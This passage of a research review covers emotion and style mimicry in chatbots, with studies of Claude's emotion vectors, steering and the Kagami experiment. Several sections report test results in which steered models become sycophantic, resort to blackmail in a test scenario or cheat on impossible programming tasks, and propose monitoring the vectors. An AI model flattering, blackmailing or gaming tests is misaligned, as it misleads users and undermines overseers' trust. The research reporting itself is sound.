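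Some of this convergence may have little to do with emotion. Fazzi and colleagues note that agents often finished their conversations early and then repeated farewells until the 20 rounds were up, and two speakers saying goodbye will sound alike whatever their moods. But Gemma 2 had already converged by round 8, so farewells probably don't explain all of the convergence. The scoring program's ratings also matched human ratings imperfectly, with correlations of 0.59 for valence and 0.72 for arousal.

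The models were small and are now old, but newer ones have a similar problem. *Stable Personas* (2026) followed strongly expressed personas through 18-turn conversations. Between turns 6 and 18, the models' descriptions of their own persona in a questionnaire hardly changed, but observers' ratings of how strongly the persona came across fell by 5.5 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.6 for Claude.

Vekić and colleagues found a related gap in their plants, whose stored emotions agreed only moderately with the sentiment in their replies. Subaharan's curves show only that the stored mood changed smoothly. The replies could still have been erratic, or politely cheerful throughout. Repeating the state in the prompt at every turn, as Subaharan did, might keep a model's replies closer to its stored mood than one instruction at the start would. Researchers could compare the two methods directly with few resources,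 but they would need to score the replies separately from the stored numbers.

### What people notice

People disagree about how moods should change, which limits human judgement as a test of whether a mood changes at the right speed. In *Agent Sociodrama* (Qi, Zhang and Yoon, 2026), a language model decides how each event affects a character's mood, which can change by at most 0.3 per round on a scale from 0 to 1. Thirteen people judged whether the mood in a sample of these updates should rise, fall or stay the same. Their agreement was only 0.184, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When at least seven of them agreed, the model matched the majority 88.2% of the time. If people often can't agree on the direction of a change, there probably isn't one correct value for α or μ.

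*Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling* reports one of the few tests with real users, in which 96 students tried a companion called Auri in daily life. For 15 of them, the developers switched off Auri's emotional component for the first week and restored it for the second. The share of this group who chose one of the top two of four ratings for the appropriateness of Auri's responses rose from 20.0% to 66.7% (*p* = 0.04).

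That increase is less impressive when compared with the results for the 12 students who had the complete system in both weeks. Their share also rose to 66.7%, from 50.0%, although nothing about their agent had changed. The two groups were even more alike in their ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of how their mood changed after talking to Auri. The average rose from 3.20 to 3.93 in the group that regained the emotional component, and from 3.17 to 3.83 in the group that had never lost it. Most of this improvement in ratings probably came from another week with Auri, as people got used to it and it accumulated memories of them.

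The other 42 students compared the complete Auri with an ordinary chatbot that remembered facts but had no emotional state. They rated their change in mood higher with Auri, at 3.67 against 3.24 (*p* = 0.004). But they used Auri for five days and the chatbot for two, and Auri also had a simulated daily life to talk about. Hearing about its day may have improved their mood more than its emotional state did.

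## Emotion representations inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

When a developer stores an agent's mood as text or numbers, the model may not act on it. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, instead examines a model without an added emotional state, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It investigates how the model represents emotions, whose emotions it represents and whether these representations affect its replies. Like the other studies here, it takes no position on whether a model feels anything.

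### From stories to emotion vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A concept can correspond to a direction in these activations, meaning a pattern of increases and decreases across the list. A direction that corresponds to an emotion is called an emotion vector.

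To find such directions, the team listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding". For each word, Claude wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in all. The instructions banned the emotion word and its synonyms, so an angry character might set a mug down so hard that it shatters. The team then ran the stories back through Claude and averaged its activations over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear.

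For each emotion *e*, the researchers took the average activations for its stories, **m**ₑ, and subtracted the average over all the emotions, **m**:

**v**ₑ = **m**ₑ − **m**

This removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. The result can still contain patterns unrelated to emotion. The team therefore ran emotionally neutral dialogues through Claude, found the main directions in which their activations varied, **p**₁, **p**₂ and so on, and kept enough of them to explain half the variation. They removed these directions from each vector:

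**v**ₑ′ = **v**ₑ − Σ (**v**ₑ · **p**ₖ) **p**ₖ

An emotion vector is active at a given token to the extent that the token's activations point in the same direction.

The researchers checked that the vectors had the right meanings. In a large collection of ordinary documents, each vector was most active in passages about its own emotion. The "sad" vector made words such as "grief" and "lonely" more likely to come next. The researchers also varied the dose in a message from a user who reported taking Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). A word-list program such as VADER would have given every version of the message the same score, because only the number changed.

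The vectors differ most along a direction that correlates with human ratings of valence (0.81 across the 45 emotions that had ratings), and second most along one that correlates with ratings of arousal (0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since even simple word statistics can produce a similar arrangement.

### Steering

An emotion vector could be active without having any effect on what the model writes. To find out, researchers add the vector to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering:

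**h**′ = **h** + *s* × *n* × **v**/‖**v**‖

Here **h** stands for the original activations, *n* is their average length at that layer, and *s* is the steering strength. At *s* = 0.05, the added vector is 5% as long as typical activations. A negative *s* pushes the model away from the emotion.

The researchers first tested how emotion vectors affect Claude's preferences. They had Claude choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, and turned its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, putting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Steering with the "blissful" vector while Claude read an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Emotion vectors therefore affect Claude's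 choices as well as its tone.

### Prompts where copying the user would be wrong

When a user shares sad news, the "sad" vector may be active because the user is sad or because Claude is about to write a sad reply. To tell these apart, the team wrote eight prompts that should mostly call for a reply with a different emotion from the user's message. One user was nervous about AI, one had lost a job after fifteen years, and one complained that Claude's last answer was useless. Another had put their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency, one was ignoring chest pains, and one planned to drive all night without sleep. Of the last two, one was bored by a sales report and the other was delighted by 3,000-year-old honey.

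The researchers compared the emotion vectors at two points: the last full stop in the user's message, and the colon after the word "Assistant", which is the last token before the reply. The correlation between them was 0.11. If Claude had carried the user's emotion forward, the correlation would have been close to 1.

Claude then wrote the first 20 tokens of each reply. Activations at the colon just before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with those in the reply, compared with 0.59 for activations at the end of the user's message. So the model had largely set the tone of its reply before it started writing, and it did not simply copy the user's tone.

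However, 0.59 is far from zero, although some of it probably comes from the shared topic, as it did with companion chatbots. The reported correlation of 0.11 between the user's message and the colon is also close to the lowest possible value. If all three figures came from the same measurements, the other two imply a minimum of about 0.10, even allowing for rounding. The 0.11 may come from a different set of vectors, in which case it may exaggerate how separate the two emotions are.

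The prompts were also deliberately unusual. They show that Claude can avoid copying a user when copying would be wrong, but not how much it mirrors people in everyday conversations. To measure that, researchers would need ordinary messages of varying emotional intensity, from which they could calculate slopes like those for Replika and Character.AI.

The "loving" vector became more active between the user's message and the colon in all eight cases. It was also active before the reply in 12 other prompts, ranging from a child's first steps to a break-in. Since this happened whether the user was frightened, bored or delighted, it looks more like part of Claude's persona baseline than a reaction to distress. In Scherer's terms, it resembles a warm stance that persists while other emotions change.

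Claude can also share one part of a user's emotion but not another. In one transcript, a user was very excited to be talking to an AI. The "happy" vector was active in both the user's message and Claude's reply, while the "calm" vector was active only in the reply. Claude seems to have matched the user's valence but not their arousal, though this is a single example the team picked.

Another test came closer to separating mirroring from appraisal. A user wrote that they felt "really great" after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. The dose was 1,000 milligrams in one version and 8,000 in the other. This reverses the test suggested for companion chatbots by keeping the wording and changing the event. The user was equally cheerful in both versions, so a mirroring agent would respond to both in the same way. But the "terrified" vector was clearly more active before Claude's reply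 to the larger, life-threatening dose, as one would expect from a system that appraises events. This doesn't show that Claude judges events by its own goals, as appraisal theory requires, because the vector may simply indicate that someone is in danger.

### One set of vectors for whoever is speaking

To answer an angry user calmly, a model needs to represent the user's anger and the agent's calm at the same time. The team generated dialogues between a human and an assistant with randomly assigned emotions, such as an excited human and a melancholy assistant, and extracted four kinds of emotion vector from them.

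| Whose emotion | While the human is speaking | While the assistant is speaking |
|---|---|---|
| The human's | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| The assistant's | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two kinds of present-speaker vector were very similar, as were the two kinds of other-speaker vector. But present-speaker vectors were nearly orthogonal (at right angles) to other-speaker vectors. Activations can therefore move far in the direction for "the other speaker is angry" without moving much towards "the present speaker is angry".

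Subaharan's agent couldn't keep the user's emotion separate from its own, because the words of both changed the same valence number. Claude can represent the two separately, which makes a calm reply to an angry user possible but doesn't guarantee one, because later steps in the computation could still copy the user's anger into the reply.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2". Claude seems to use one set of vectors for whoever is speaking and another for the other speaker. The researchers found no special representation of Claude's own emotions, though they may have missed one. They also found that the other-speaker vectors contain some information about how the current speaker might react. They suggest this could be part of a mechanism that regulates how emotions develop over a conversation, but they haven't shown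 that one exists.

### No lasting mood found

Claude's emotion vectors mostly represent whatever emotion matters at that point in the text, whereas a person who receives terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. If Claude writes a story about a frightened character, the vectors represent the character's fear, and they may go back to representing Claude's own tone when the story ends.

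Earlier text does have some influence on the emotion vectors. In one test, a user said their marriage had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described an anniversary party in identical words. In the model's late layers, the "happy" vector was less active in the "hard" version, even during the description of the party. The difference was especially large just before the reply.

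The team also looked directly for a lasting emotional state. They wrote dialogues in which a character had a stated emotion but might hide it or talk about something else, and trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the model's activations. With 15 emotions to choose from, guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. The classifier was right 76% of the time when the character hid the emotion, 76% when the character wrote an unrelated story, and 39% when the character discussed a neutral topic.

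When the team tried the classifier on ordinary documents, it responded only weakly, and most strongly to passages with little emotional content. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of their dialogues. The search therefore failed to find a lasting state, but one could still exist in a form that this kind of classifier can't detect.

### How a model can be consistent without a mood

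A model without a lasting mood can still behave consistently, because it can look back at earlier text through a process called attention. For each token, a layer stores two lists of numbers: a key, which helps the model find the token again, and a value, which holds the information to retrieve. When the model processes a new token, it computes a query **q**, compares it with the earlier keys **k**ᵢ, and takes a weighted average of the values **u**ᵢ:

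result = Σ *w*ᵢ**u**ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is proportional to exp(**q** · **k**ᵢ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the number of entries in a key. The better a key matches the query, the more its value contributes.

When the traveller asks a practical question, the model can use attention to retrieve information from the message about the hospital and produce a concerned tone again. The team saw something similar in 16 short texts that each described two people with different emotions. When a text later mentioned the first person again, the vector for that person's emotion became active again, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low.

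Repeated recall may look the same to the traveller as a lasting mood, but it lacks inertia, because nothing limits how far the tone can move from one message to the next. It also stops working if the application deletes the hospital message to save space, whereas a mood stored outside the model would remain.

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested whether stored keys and values can carry emotional information that isn't visible in the text. They studied seven open-weight models. Each model wrote six short passages about each of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". In the stricter version of the experiment, each model wrote without steering. The researchers then ran the finished text through the model again, adding a positive or negative valence vector only during the passages about one zone. Finally, they turned off the steering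 and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in.

The visible words were the same in every condition, so any difference in the models' choices had to come from the stored keys and values. Positive steering made the models more likely to choose the zone, negative steering made them less likely to, and stronger steering had a larger effect. The result was robust in five of the seven models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. Adding random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects.

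This hidden trace works more like a place's good or bad reputation than a mood, which would belong to a particular character and affect how it responded to other things too. In three models, Berg and Kaiser changed the passages to describe visits by someone called Maya. Steering during Maya's visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits (0.99 to 1.08 times as much). The models also expected a third person, who had never been to either zone, to share the preference.

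Ordinary use involves no steering, so the stored keys and values depend entirely on the text. They can hold the model's interpretation of the hospital news, but they keep no record of anything outside the transcript. The experiment therefore makes it more plausible that attention can carry emotion forward, but it doesn't show that agents have a mood independent of the conversation.

One of the models, OLMo-2-32B, also showed a simple form of emotional regulation. Berg and Kaiser gave it a tool that cleared an unexplained "adjustment", which was the steering. It used the tool in about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, compared with 4–5% under positive steering and about 7% under random steering.

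### Sycophancy and harshness

Claude's usual tone is loving and calm, but too much of either can make it sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" in a test of this behaviour, its replies became more sycophantic. Steering away from these emotions made them less sycophantic but harsher. Steering towards "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made them harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy.

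In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future and was scared to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude politely disagreed, explained that people remember coincidences and forget misses, suggested a way to test the belief, and took the fear seriously. With "loving" at a strength of 0.1, it called the paintings "a profound gift". With "loving" at −0.1, it raised much the same objections as it did without steering but left out the comfort. With "calm" at −0.1, it swore, said the user was having a breakdown, and demanded that they see a psychiatrist immediately.

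The "loving" reply encouraged a frightened user to paint sunrises, which was sycophantic but did not mirror the user's fear. Replika similarly kept a steady, caring tone but agreed too much. The result for "calm" also matters because a developer who wants a steady persona might well choose calm as its baseline.

However, the unsteered reply was both kind and accurate, so warmth and honesty can go together. Steering applies the same emotion to the whole reply, but Claude normally varies it from one part to the next. When another user believed that their late grandfather was flickering the lights, the "loving" vector was strongly active when Claude acknowledged the comfort this belief gave them and less active when it explained that brains are good at finding patterns. A model that is warm about the person's feelings and more neutral about the facts may avoid much of the trade-off.

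Steering with the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 also raised the rate of blackmail in one test scenario from 22% to 72%. The same vector made cheating on impossible programming tasks more common.

### A more sombre tone after post-training

Anthropic trains its models in two main stages. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, most of it written by people, and post-training teaches it to act as an assistant. Anthropic's researchers compared Claude before and after post-training by measuring the same emotion vectors just before it replied to neutral and emotionally difficult prompts.

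After post-training, the vectors for "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable", "gloomy" and "sad" were more active, and those for "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic", "spiteful" and "obstinate" were less active. Claude's tone became less excited and less positive.

One prompt called Claude "basically perfect". Before post-training, the model replied that it was "flattered by your kind words", though it also admitted to having flaws. After post-training, it replied that such praise "makes me a bit uncomfortable", and the vectors for "jubilant" and "ecstatic" were less active. Sofroniew and colleagues see this as consistent with training the model not to mirror a flatterer's excitement.

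But a change in the persona baseline could explain most of this. The changes in the vectors for neutral and difficult prompts correlated at 0.90, so post-training made Claude more sombre in much the same way whatever the user wrote. An agent can be more sombre on average and still react just as strongly when the user's emotion rises. The changes were somewhat larger for difficult prompts, and flattery produced some of the largest, so Claude may also have begun to mirror flatterers less. Sending both versions the same compliment at several levels of enthusiasm would show which explanation is right.

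The model stayed warm despite its more sombre tone. When a user said they had stopped talking to most people because only Claude understood them, the "loving" and "empathetic" vectors were highly active both before and after post-training, but the post-trained model was more direct about its concern. The traveller whose father has recovered should get a glad reply, but it's less clear how a gloomier baseline affects replies to good news, because the comparison concentrated on neutral and difficult situations.

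The comparison also assumes that each vector means the same thing before and after post-training. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) provides some support for this. In three sizes of Gemma 2, Google's family of open models, training the model to follow instructions hardly changed how its emotion vectors were arranged.

### Proposals for training

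Sofroniew and colleagues are very uncertain about how developers should use these findings. They suggest aiming for the emotional profile of a trusted adviser, who can disagree honestly and warmly, or making sycophancy depend less on emotion. They warn against simply penalising negative emotion in replies. A model trained this way might fail to react to something worrying, or might learn to hide the emotion while the underlying representation still influenced it.

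The team also proposes monitoring the vectors while people use the model, so that a spike in the "desperate" vector, for example, would trigger closer checks. More ambitiously, they suggest changing the pretraining data. If emotional habits come mostly from human writing, developers could include more examples of people, and perhaps AI characters, who stay composed under pressure and are kind without giving in. The team hasn't tested any of these proposals. Changing the data would take the most work, but unlike steering, it wouldn't force one emotion onto every sentence.

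### Replications in open models

Other researchers can't inspect Claude's activations, so they have repeated parts of the study on open models. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) follows the original method most closely, using the same 171 emotion words and 205,200 new stories with the pretrained version of Gemma 2 27B. The vectors again differed mainly in valence, which had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings. The correlation for arousal reached 0.67, but only in late layers and with all 171 emotions, so Hollowell doesn't count the arousal result as replicated.

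The version of Gemma that Hollowell tested had received no training as an assistant, which supports the view that emotion vectors come from pretraining. Part of their arrangement also comes from the words. When Hollowell used only the numbers that Gemma assigns to each token before any layer processes it, the correlation with valence was already 0.48.

The choice of stories also affects the results. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur et al., 2026) studied two small models, Gemma-4-E4B and Apertus-8B. The correlation with valence peaked at 0.83 and 0.76. For arousal, it reached 0.41 and 0.45 with stories written by Gemma, but no more than 0.21 with stories written by Apertus. Claude wrote the stories for the Anthropic study, so that study's vectors may partly reflect how Claude tends to portray emotions in fiction. It's reassuring that *Latent Structure of Affective Representations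 in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) found a similar arrangement using Reddit comments written by people. The arrangement matched human ratings in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B.

There is less evidence about steering. *Gemotions*, a project page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports a version of the blackmail test with Gemma 4 31B. The model resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs without steering, 89% when steered towards "desperate", 82% towards "calm" and 91% away from "calm". With 100 runs per condition, even the largest gap could be due to chance, though the page presents the results as proof that the vectors influence behaviour.

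None of these projects repeated the eight-prompt test or the comparison of the two speakers, so the findings that matter most for mirroring come from a single model.

### PERSONA: choosing traits before every reply

*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used steering to adapt an agent's character during a conversation. Its ten vectors represent personality traits instead of emotions, with one vector for each end of five standard dimensions, such as "outgoing" and "solitary" or "nervous" and "calm". To extract a vector, the researchers had a model answer questions under instructions that encouraged the trait and again under instructions that discouraged it. They averaged the model's activations for each set of answers, then subtracted the second average from the first.

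Before each reply, the model makes an extra pass over the character's description and the latest message. It chooses a coefficient α between −2 and 2 for each of the five dimensions. The software ignores coefficients between −0.5 and 0.5 and adds up the rest:

**v** = Σ αᵢ**v**ᵢ

The software adds this combined vector to the activations while the model writes the reply. For the traveller's message about the hospital, the model might set agreeableness to 1, neuroticism to −1 and openness to 0.3. The software would make the reply more compassionate and less nervous, and leave openness unchanged.

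The team tested this on 100 conversations with eight scenarios each. Judges compared each steered reply with an unsteered reply from the same model and preferred the steered one in 73% to 91% of cases, depending on the model. For depth and relevance of information, they preferred the steered reply in only 48% to 61% of cases.

In one scenario, a food-truck owner called Marcus gets a friendly invitation to join a local association while struggling to keep up with customers. Without steering, he thanks the sender and calmly explains that he needs to manage his time better. With steering that lowers his conscientiousness, he answers "Yeah, yeah, I hear you" and adds that he is "swamped". The second reply fits his situation better and clearly doesn't copy the sender's friendliness. But the benchmark specified that Marcus should sound overwhelmed, so the example is stronger evidence that steering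 helps a model express a suitable emotion than that the model can choose one.

A well-written prompt might work nearly as well as steering with vectors. On a separate test of fixed personality traits, the vectors scored 9.60, compared with 9.43 for prompts that described the trait in detail and 8.39 for prompts with a single adjective. Steering also has little room to make an ordinary assistant kinder. Even at double strength (2), the "compassionate" vector raised the compassion score from an unsteered 90.8 out of 100 to 97.1, and the "calm" vector had no benefit because the unsteered model already scored 96.1.

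Choosing traits afresh for each reply also blurs the difference between emotion and personality. When Marcus is stressed for an afternoon, the software represents this by making him less conscientious. Nothing in the formula ties the new coefficients to the previous ones, so the traveller could in principle meet a slightly different character after every message. This didn't seem to be a problem in the team's tests, where judges also rated the steered replies as more consistent with the character's role. A safer design might keep the personality coefficients fixed, steer with emotion vectors and limit how fast their strengths can change, for instance with first-order smoothing. The agent's concern about the hospital could then rise and gradually fade while its personality stayed the same.

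## Testing mimicry against a steady style in the Kagami chatbot

Rules that slow changes in an agent's mood are based on the assumption that sudden changes of tone bother people. Many chatbot designers have instead assumed that a companion should adapt to each user as closely as it can. People who get on well tend to start speaking alike, so a chatbot that matches its user's style might feel more personal. *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025) tested this idea with 162 American adults, who each chatted for ten minutes with a companion called Kagami. One version adapted its style to the user's, and the other kept its own.

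Style is broader than emotion. It includes formality, sentence length and the use of small words such as pronouns and articles, so an agent could copy a user's style without becoming sad or angry. But copying either style or emotion makes the agent's manner depend on the user.

### How Kagami adapted to its users

In the steady version, GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, had a fixed instruction to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". Before each reply in the adaptive version, software counted pronouns, articles, prepositions and similar words in the user's last five messages. It turned the counts into an instruction such as "Adopt a casual, friendly, and social tone in your response" and added it to the prompt. Participants didn't know which version they had.

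The researchers also varied Kagami's picture. Some participants saw no picture, some chose one of seven animals, and some described a character, such as "a wise old owl wearing reading glasses", for an image model to draw. The three picture conditions and two styles made six groups of about 27 people each.

Before collecting data, Brandt and Wang registered their predictions and planned analyses. They expected an adaptive style to improve people's ratings. They also expected a picture that the user had chosen or created to do better than no picture, and a created picture with an adaptive style to do best.

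### The steady version did better

After the chat, participants rated Kagami on seven scales from 1 to 5. The table shows ω², an estimate of how much of the variation in ratings each factor explains.

| Rating | Effect of style, ω² | Effect of picture, ω² |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.035 (*p* = 0.009) | 0.012 (*p* = 0.138) |
| Seeming humanlike | 0.027 (*p* = 0.022) | 0.000 (*p* = 0.470) |
| Personalisation | 0.019 (*p* = 0.046) | 0.000 (*p* = 0.438) |
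| Trust | 0.016 (*p* = 0.056) | 0.017 (*p* = 0.089) |
| Engagement | 0.013 (*p* = 0.072) | 0.022 (*p* = 0.057) |
| Rapport | 0.011 (*p* = 0.093) | 0.040 (*p* = 0.013) |
| Social presence | 0.006 (*p* = 0.151) | 0.019 (*p* = 0.080) |

The steady version scored significantly higher on satisfaction, seeming humanlike and personalisation, contrary to the prediction. The effects are small. Style explained about 3.5% of the variation in satisfaction and 1.9% in how personal Kagami felt. The abstract reports a difference in satisfaction of 0.35 standard deviations, although the test statistic implies about 0.42. None of the three differences would remain significant after a standard correction for testing seven scales. This evidence is therefore too weak to call mimicry harmful, but there is no sign that it helped.

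Style had no significant effect on rapport (feeling connected, comfortable, cared about and respected), but the picture did. People who had created a picture rated their rapport at 3.96, compared with 3.53 for those who had picked an animal from a menu. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no picture, so creating a picture may not have increased rapport, and picking one may have lowered it. Brandt and Wang count this result as support for their prediction, but they had predicted that either kind of picture would produce more rapport than no picture. Combining a created picture with an adaptive style had no special benefit.

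The clearest result for style came from a question meant to check that the adaptive version was working. When asked whether Kagami's style seemed to adapt to the way they were talking, participants gave the steady version 4.14 and the adaptive version 3.74 (*p* = 0.003), a difference of about half a standard deviation. Brandt and Wang call this the Adaptation Paradox, because the version built to adapt seemed to adapt less.

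### Why might copying have felt less personal?

Brandt and Wang suggest that the adaptive Kagami changed its style so much from one message to the next that it no longer seemed like a single character. This is plausible, and it would fit the complaints of Replika users whose companion had become "someone else". But they came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and they didn't vary how coherent Kagami was. The survey asked whether Kagami had kept a consistent style, which would have been an obvious way to check, but the paper doesn't report the answers.

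A simpler possibility is that the adaptive version didn't adapt much more than the steady one. The researchers measured how closely Kagami's use of small words matched the user's, and found no significant difference between the two versions' averages. But the match got worse over the conversation in the steady version, by about 0.006 per turn relative to the adaptive version, which stayed roughly level. If the averages were about equal, the steady version must have matched users better at the start, when they were forming first impressions.

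The steady version could match its users without being told to copy them, because a language model reads their messages before it replies. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) studied real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and found that the models moved towards their users' style far more than people normally do with each other. The users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as they would to another person. Kagami's extra instruction may therefore have added little except a cruder adaptation, since "casual, friendly, and social" is a very rough summary of how someone uses pronouns and articles.

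The content of the fixed instruction may also matter. A friendly, moderately formal style is sensible for a chatbot talking to a stranger. A steady style that was curt or gushing might well have done worse than the adaptive version, so the experiment can't show that steadiness alone made the difference.

Software can also measure more personalisation than people notice. Language Interaction Lab's *Who Is Personalization Actually For?* (2026) describes a study of 550 real conversations and about 19,000 human judgements. People rated model-personalised replies no better than generic ones, while language-model judges rated the personalised replies highly. A developer who tested Kagami only with automatic measures could easily have picked the version that people liked less.

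### A persona that resembles the user

People seem to like chatbots that resemble them, at least when the resemblance is part of a fixed persona. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026) gave 100 people a personality questionnaire and built two chatbots for each, one with the same personality and one with the opposite. Participants talked to both and reported feeling closer to the one that shared their personality.

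According to UX Magazine's *Your Users Know It's a Machine*, 64% preferred the matching chatbot after ten minutes, and about a third preferred the opposite one. No personality trait predicted the latter preference. The article discloses that a company advised by one of the researchers partly funded the work.

A chatbot of this kind can resemble its user without following the user's latest message. An outgoing user gets an outgoing companion, which stays outgoing when the user has a quiet moment. This might explain why similarity helped here but adaptation didn't help Kagami. However, Castiello and colleagues didn't include a chatbot that copied people turn by turn, so nobody has compared the two approaches directly. People can also feel close to a chatbot without benefiting from it. In another of the team's experiments, people who were more anxious felt closer to a chatbot that sounded anxious,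 and UX Magazine reports that participants wrote more negative messages to it.

### Eight numbers for style

If sudden changes were the problem with Kagami, a developer could make it adapt more slowly. Brandt (2025), in *Navigating the Synchrony–Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots*, used messages from the Kagami experiment to simulate several ways of doing this.

Brandt describes the style of each message with a list of eight numbers:

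- informality
- sentiment, from VADER's word list
- average sentence length
- readability
- the share of social words, such as "friend"
- the share of thinking words, such as "reason"
- the share of emotional words, such as "fear"
- the share of small words such as pronouns and articles.

Sentiment is the closest of these to valence, and the share of emotional words is also related to emotion, but the other six can change while the emotion stays the same. The numbers have different units, so Brandt converts each one into standard deviations above or below the average for the steady Kagami's 1,221 messages. A value of 2 for informality means a message is two standard deviations more informal than the steady Kagami's average. The average of these converted lists is the persona's centre, **b**_c, which serves as a persona baseline for style.

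### Rules for limiting mimicry

Each rule calculates the agent's next style, **b**ₜ, from the user's current style, **u**ₜ, and the agent's previous style, **b**ₜ₋₁. Under every rule, the agent's style starts at the persona's centre.

**Uncapped** copies the user completely:

**b**ₜ = **u**ₜ

**Cap** moves towards the user, but never by more than a distance κ, which Brandt set to 0.25. With **d** = **u**ₜ − **b**ₜ₋₁ as the gap between them,

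**b**ₜ = **b**ₜ₋₁ + **d** if ‖**d**‖ ≤ κ, and otherwise **b**ₜ₋₁ + κ**d**/‖**d**‖

**Moving average** is Subaharan's smoothing rule with α = 0.5, applied to the user's current message instead of the previous exchange:

**b**ₜ = (1 − α)**b**ₜ₋₁ + α**u**ₜ

**Dead-Band** ignores small differences and copies the user completely when the difference is larger than ε, here 0.1:

**b**ₜ = **u**ₜ if ‖**d**‖ > ε, and otherwise **b**ₜ₋₁

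**Hybrid** works out the moving average first and then applies the cap to that step. The step is α**d**, so

**b**ₜ = **b**ₜ₋₁ + α**d** if ‖α**d**‖ ≤ κ, and otherwise **b**ₜ₋₁ + κ**d**/‖**d**‖

**Hybrid+Radius** adds a limit, ρ, on the distance from the persona's centre. If the Hybrid rule gives a style **h** outside that limit, the agent goes back to the edge:

**b**ₜ = **b**_c + ρ(**h** − **b**_c)/‖**h** − **b**_c‖

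The moving average makes a difference in Hybrid only when the user is within 0.5 of the agent's current style. Beyond that distance, the cap cuts half of the gap and the whole gap to the same step, since both point in the same direction. With eight features, most messages are further away than 0.5, which is why Hybrid and Cap gave practically identical results on the public datasets that Brandt also tried. Similarly, Dead-Band behaved almost exactly like Uncapped because hardly any message fell within 0.1 of the agent's current style.

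### Smooth changes don't keep the persona

Brandt gave each rule three scores. Synchrony compares the agent's style with the user's, stability compares it with the agent's own previous style, and coherence compares it with the persona. Each score is a cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

| Rule | Synchrony | Stability | Coherence |
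|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped | 1.000 | 0.542 | 0.079 |
| Hybrid | 0.829 | 0.878 | 0.106 |
| Fixed style | 0.079 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Compared with full copying, Hybrid raised stability by 62% and lowered synchrony by 17%. The agent switched between formal, neutral and informal language in 9.2% of turns, instead of 25.4%. In Brandt's example, a user begins formally and then writes "lol ok nvm. u good?" The Uncapped agent answers "yo im good!", while the Hybrid agent says "Haha, of course" and continues in its usual friendly way.

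Hybrid's coherence score of 0.106 is barely higher than the 0.079 for full copying, which is a reason to doubt Brandt's claim that it is a good compromise. The agent starts with the persona's style, but the Hybrid formula then uses only the agent's last style and the user's current one. Because nothing in the formula returns the agent to the persona, it can change smoothly and still lose its character.

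If a user's style stays one standard deviation away from Kagami's original style on all eight features, the distance between the two is √8, or about 2.8. The agent can move 0.25 closer with each message, so after about a dozen messages its style would almost match the user's. Conversations in the experiment averaged about 15 turns, so this could happen within ten minutes.

The exact coherence scores are less reliable than this argument, though. Brandt measures every feature from Kagami's own average, which puts the persona's centre almost at zero. A vector this close to zero has no meaningful direction, so a cosine with it depends largely on tiny residues such as rounding error. A Hybrid agent that had moved only slightly from its persona could therefore score as poorly as one that had moved far from it.

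The synchrony scores have a related flaw. An agent that starts near zero and moves only a tenth of the way towards the user still scores close to 1, because it already points in the user's direction. The 17% fall in synchrony therefore probably understates how much less the Hybrid agent copied.

Brandt repeated the simulation on three public collections with more than 44,000 conversations in total. Hybrid was again much more stable than full copying, but its loss of synchrony ranged from about 10% on conversations about emotional situations to 45% on casual chat between people with assigned personas. Coherence was close to zero on two collections and fell from −0.074 to −0.354 on the casual chat. The persona shouldn't be at zero on these datasets, so these coherence scores are somewhat better evidence that slowing the mimicry doesn't protect the persona.

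Hybrid+Radius didn't improve coherence in the results, although it should have solved this problem and Brandt writes that it directly improves coherence. On the casual chat, for example, its coherence was −0.357. Brandt doesn't give the value of ρ, so the limit may have been too loose to have an effect. But even a tight limit could have left the score unchanged, because pulling a style straight towards zero shortens the list of numbers without changing its direction, and the score is a cosine, which doesn't depend on length. Measuring the style's distance from the persona would show whether the limit works.

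### Smaller gains with real models

The simulation included no replies written by a chatbot. It assumed that the agent's style exactly matched the rule's calculation, which is why full copying has a synchrony of 1. Brandt also replayed 25 conversations with a language model writing the replies. Software turned the calculated style into written instructions, which the model followed as closely as it could.

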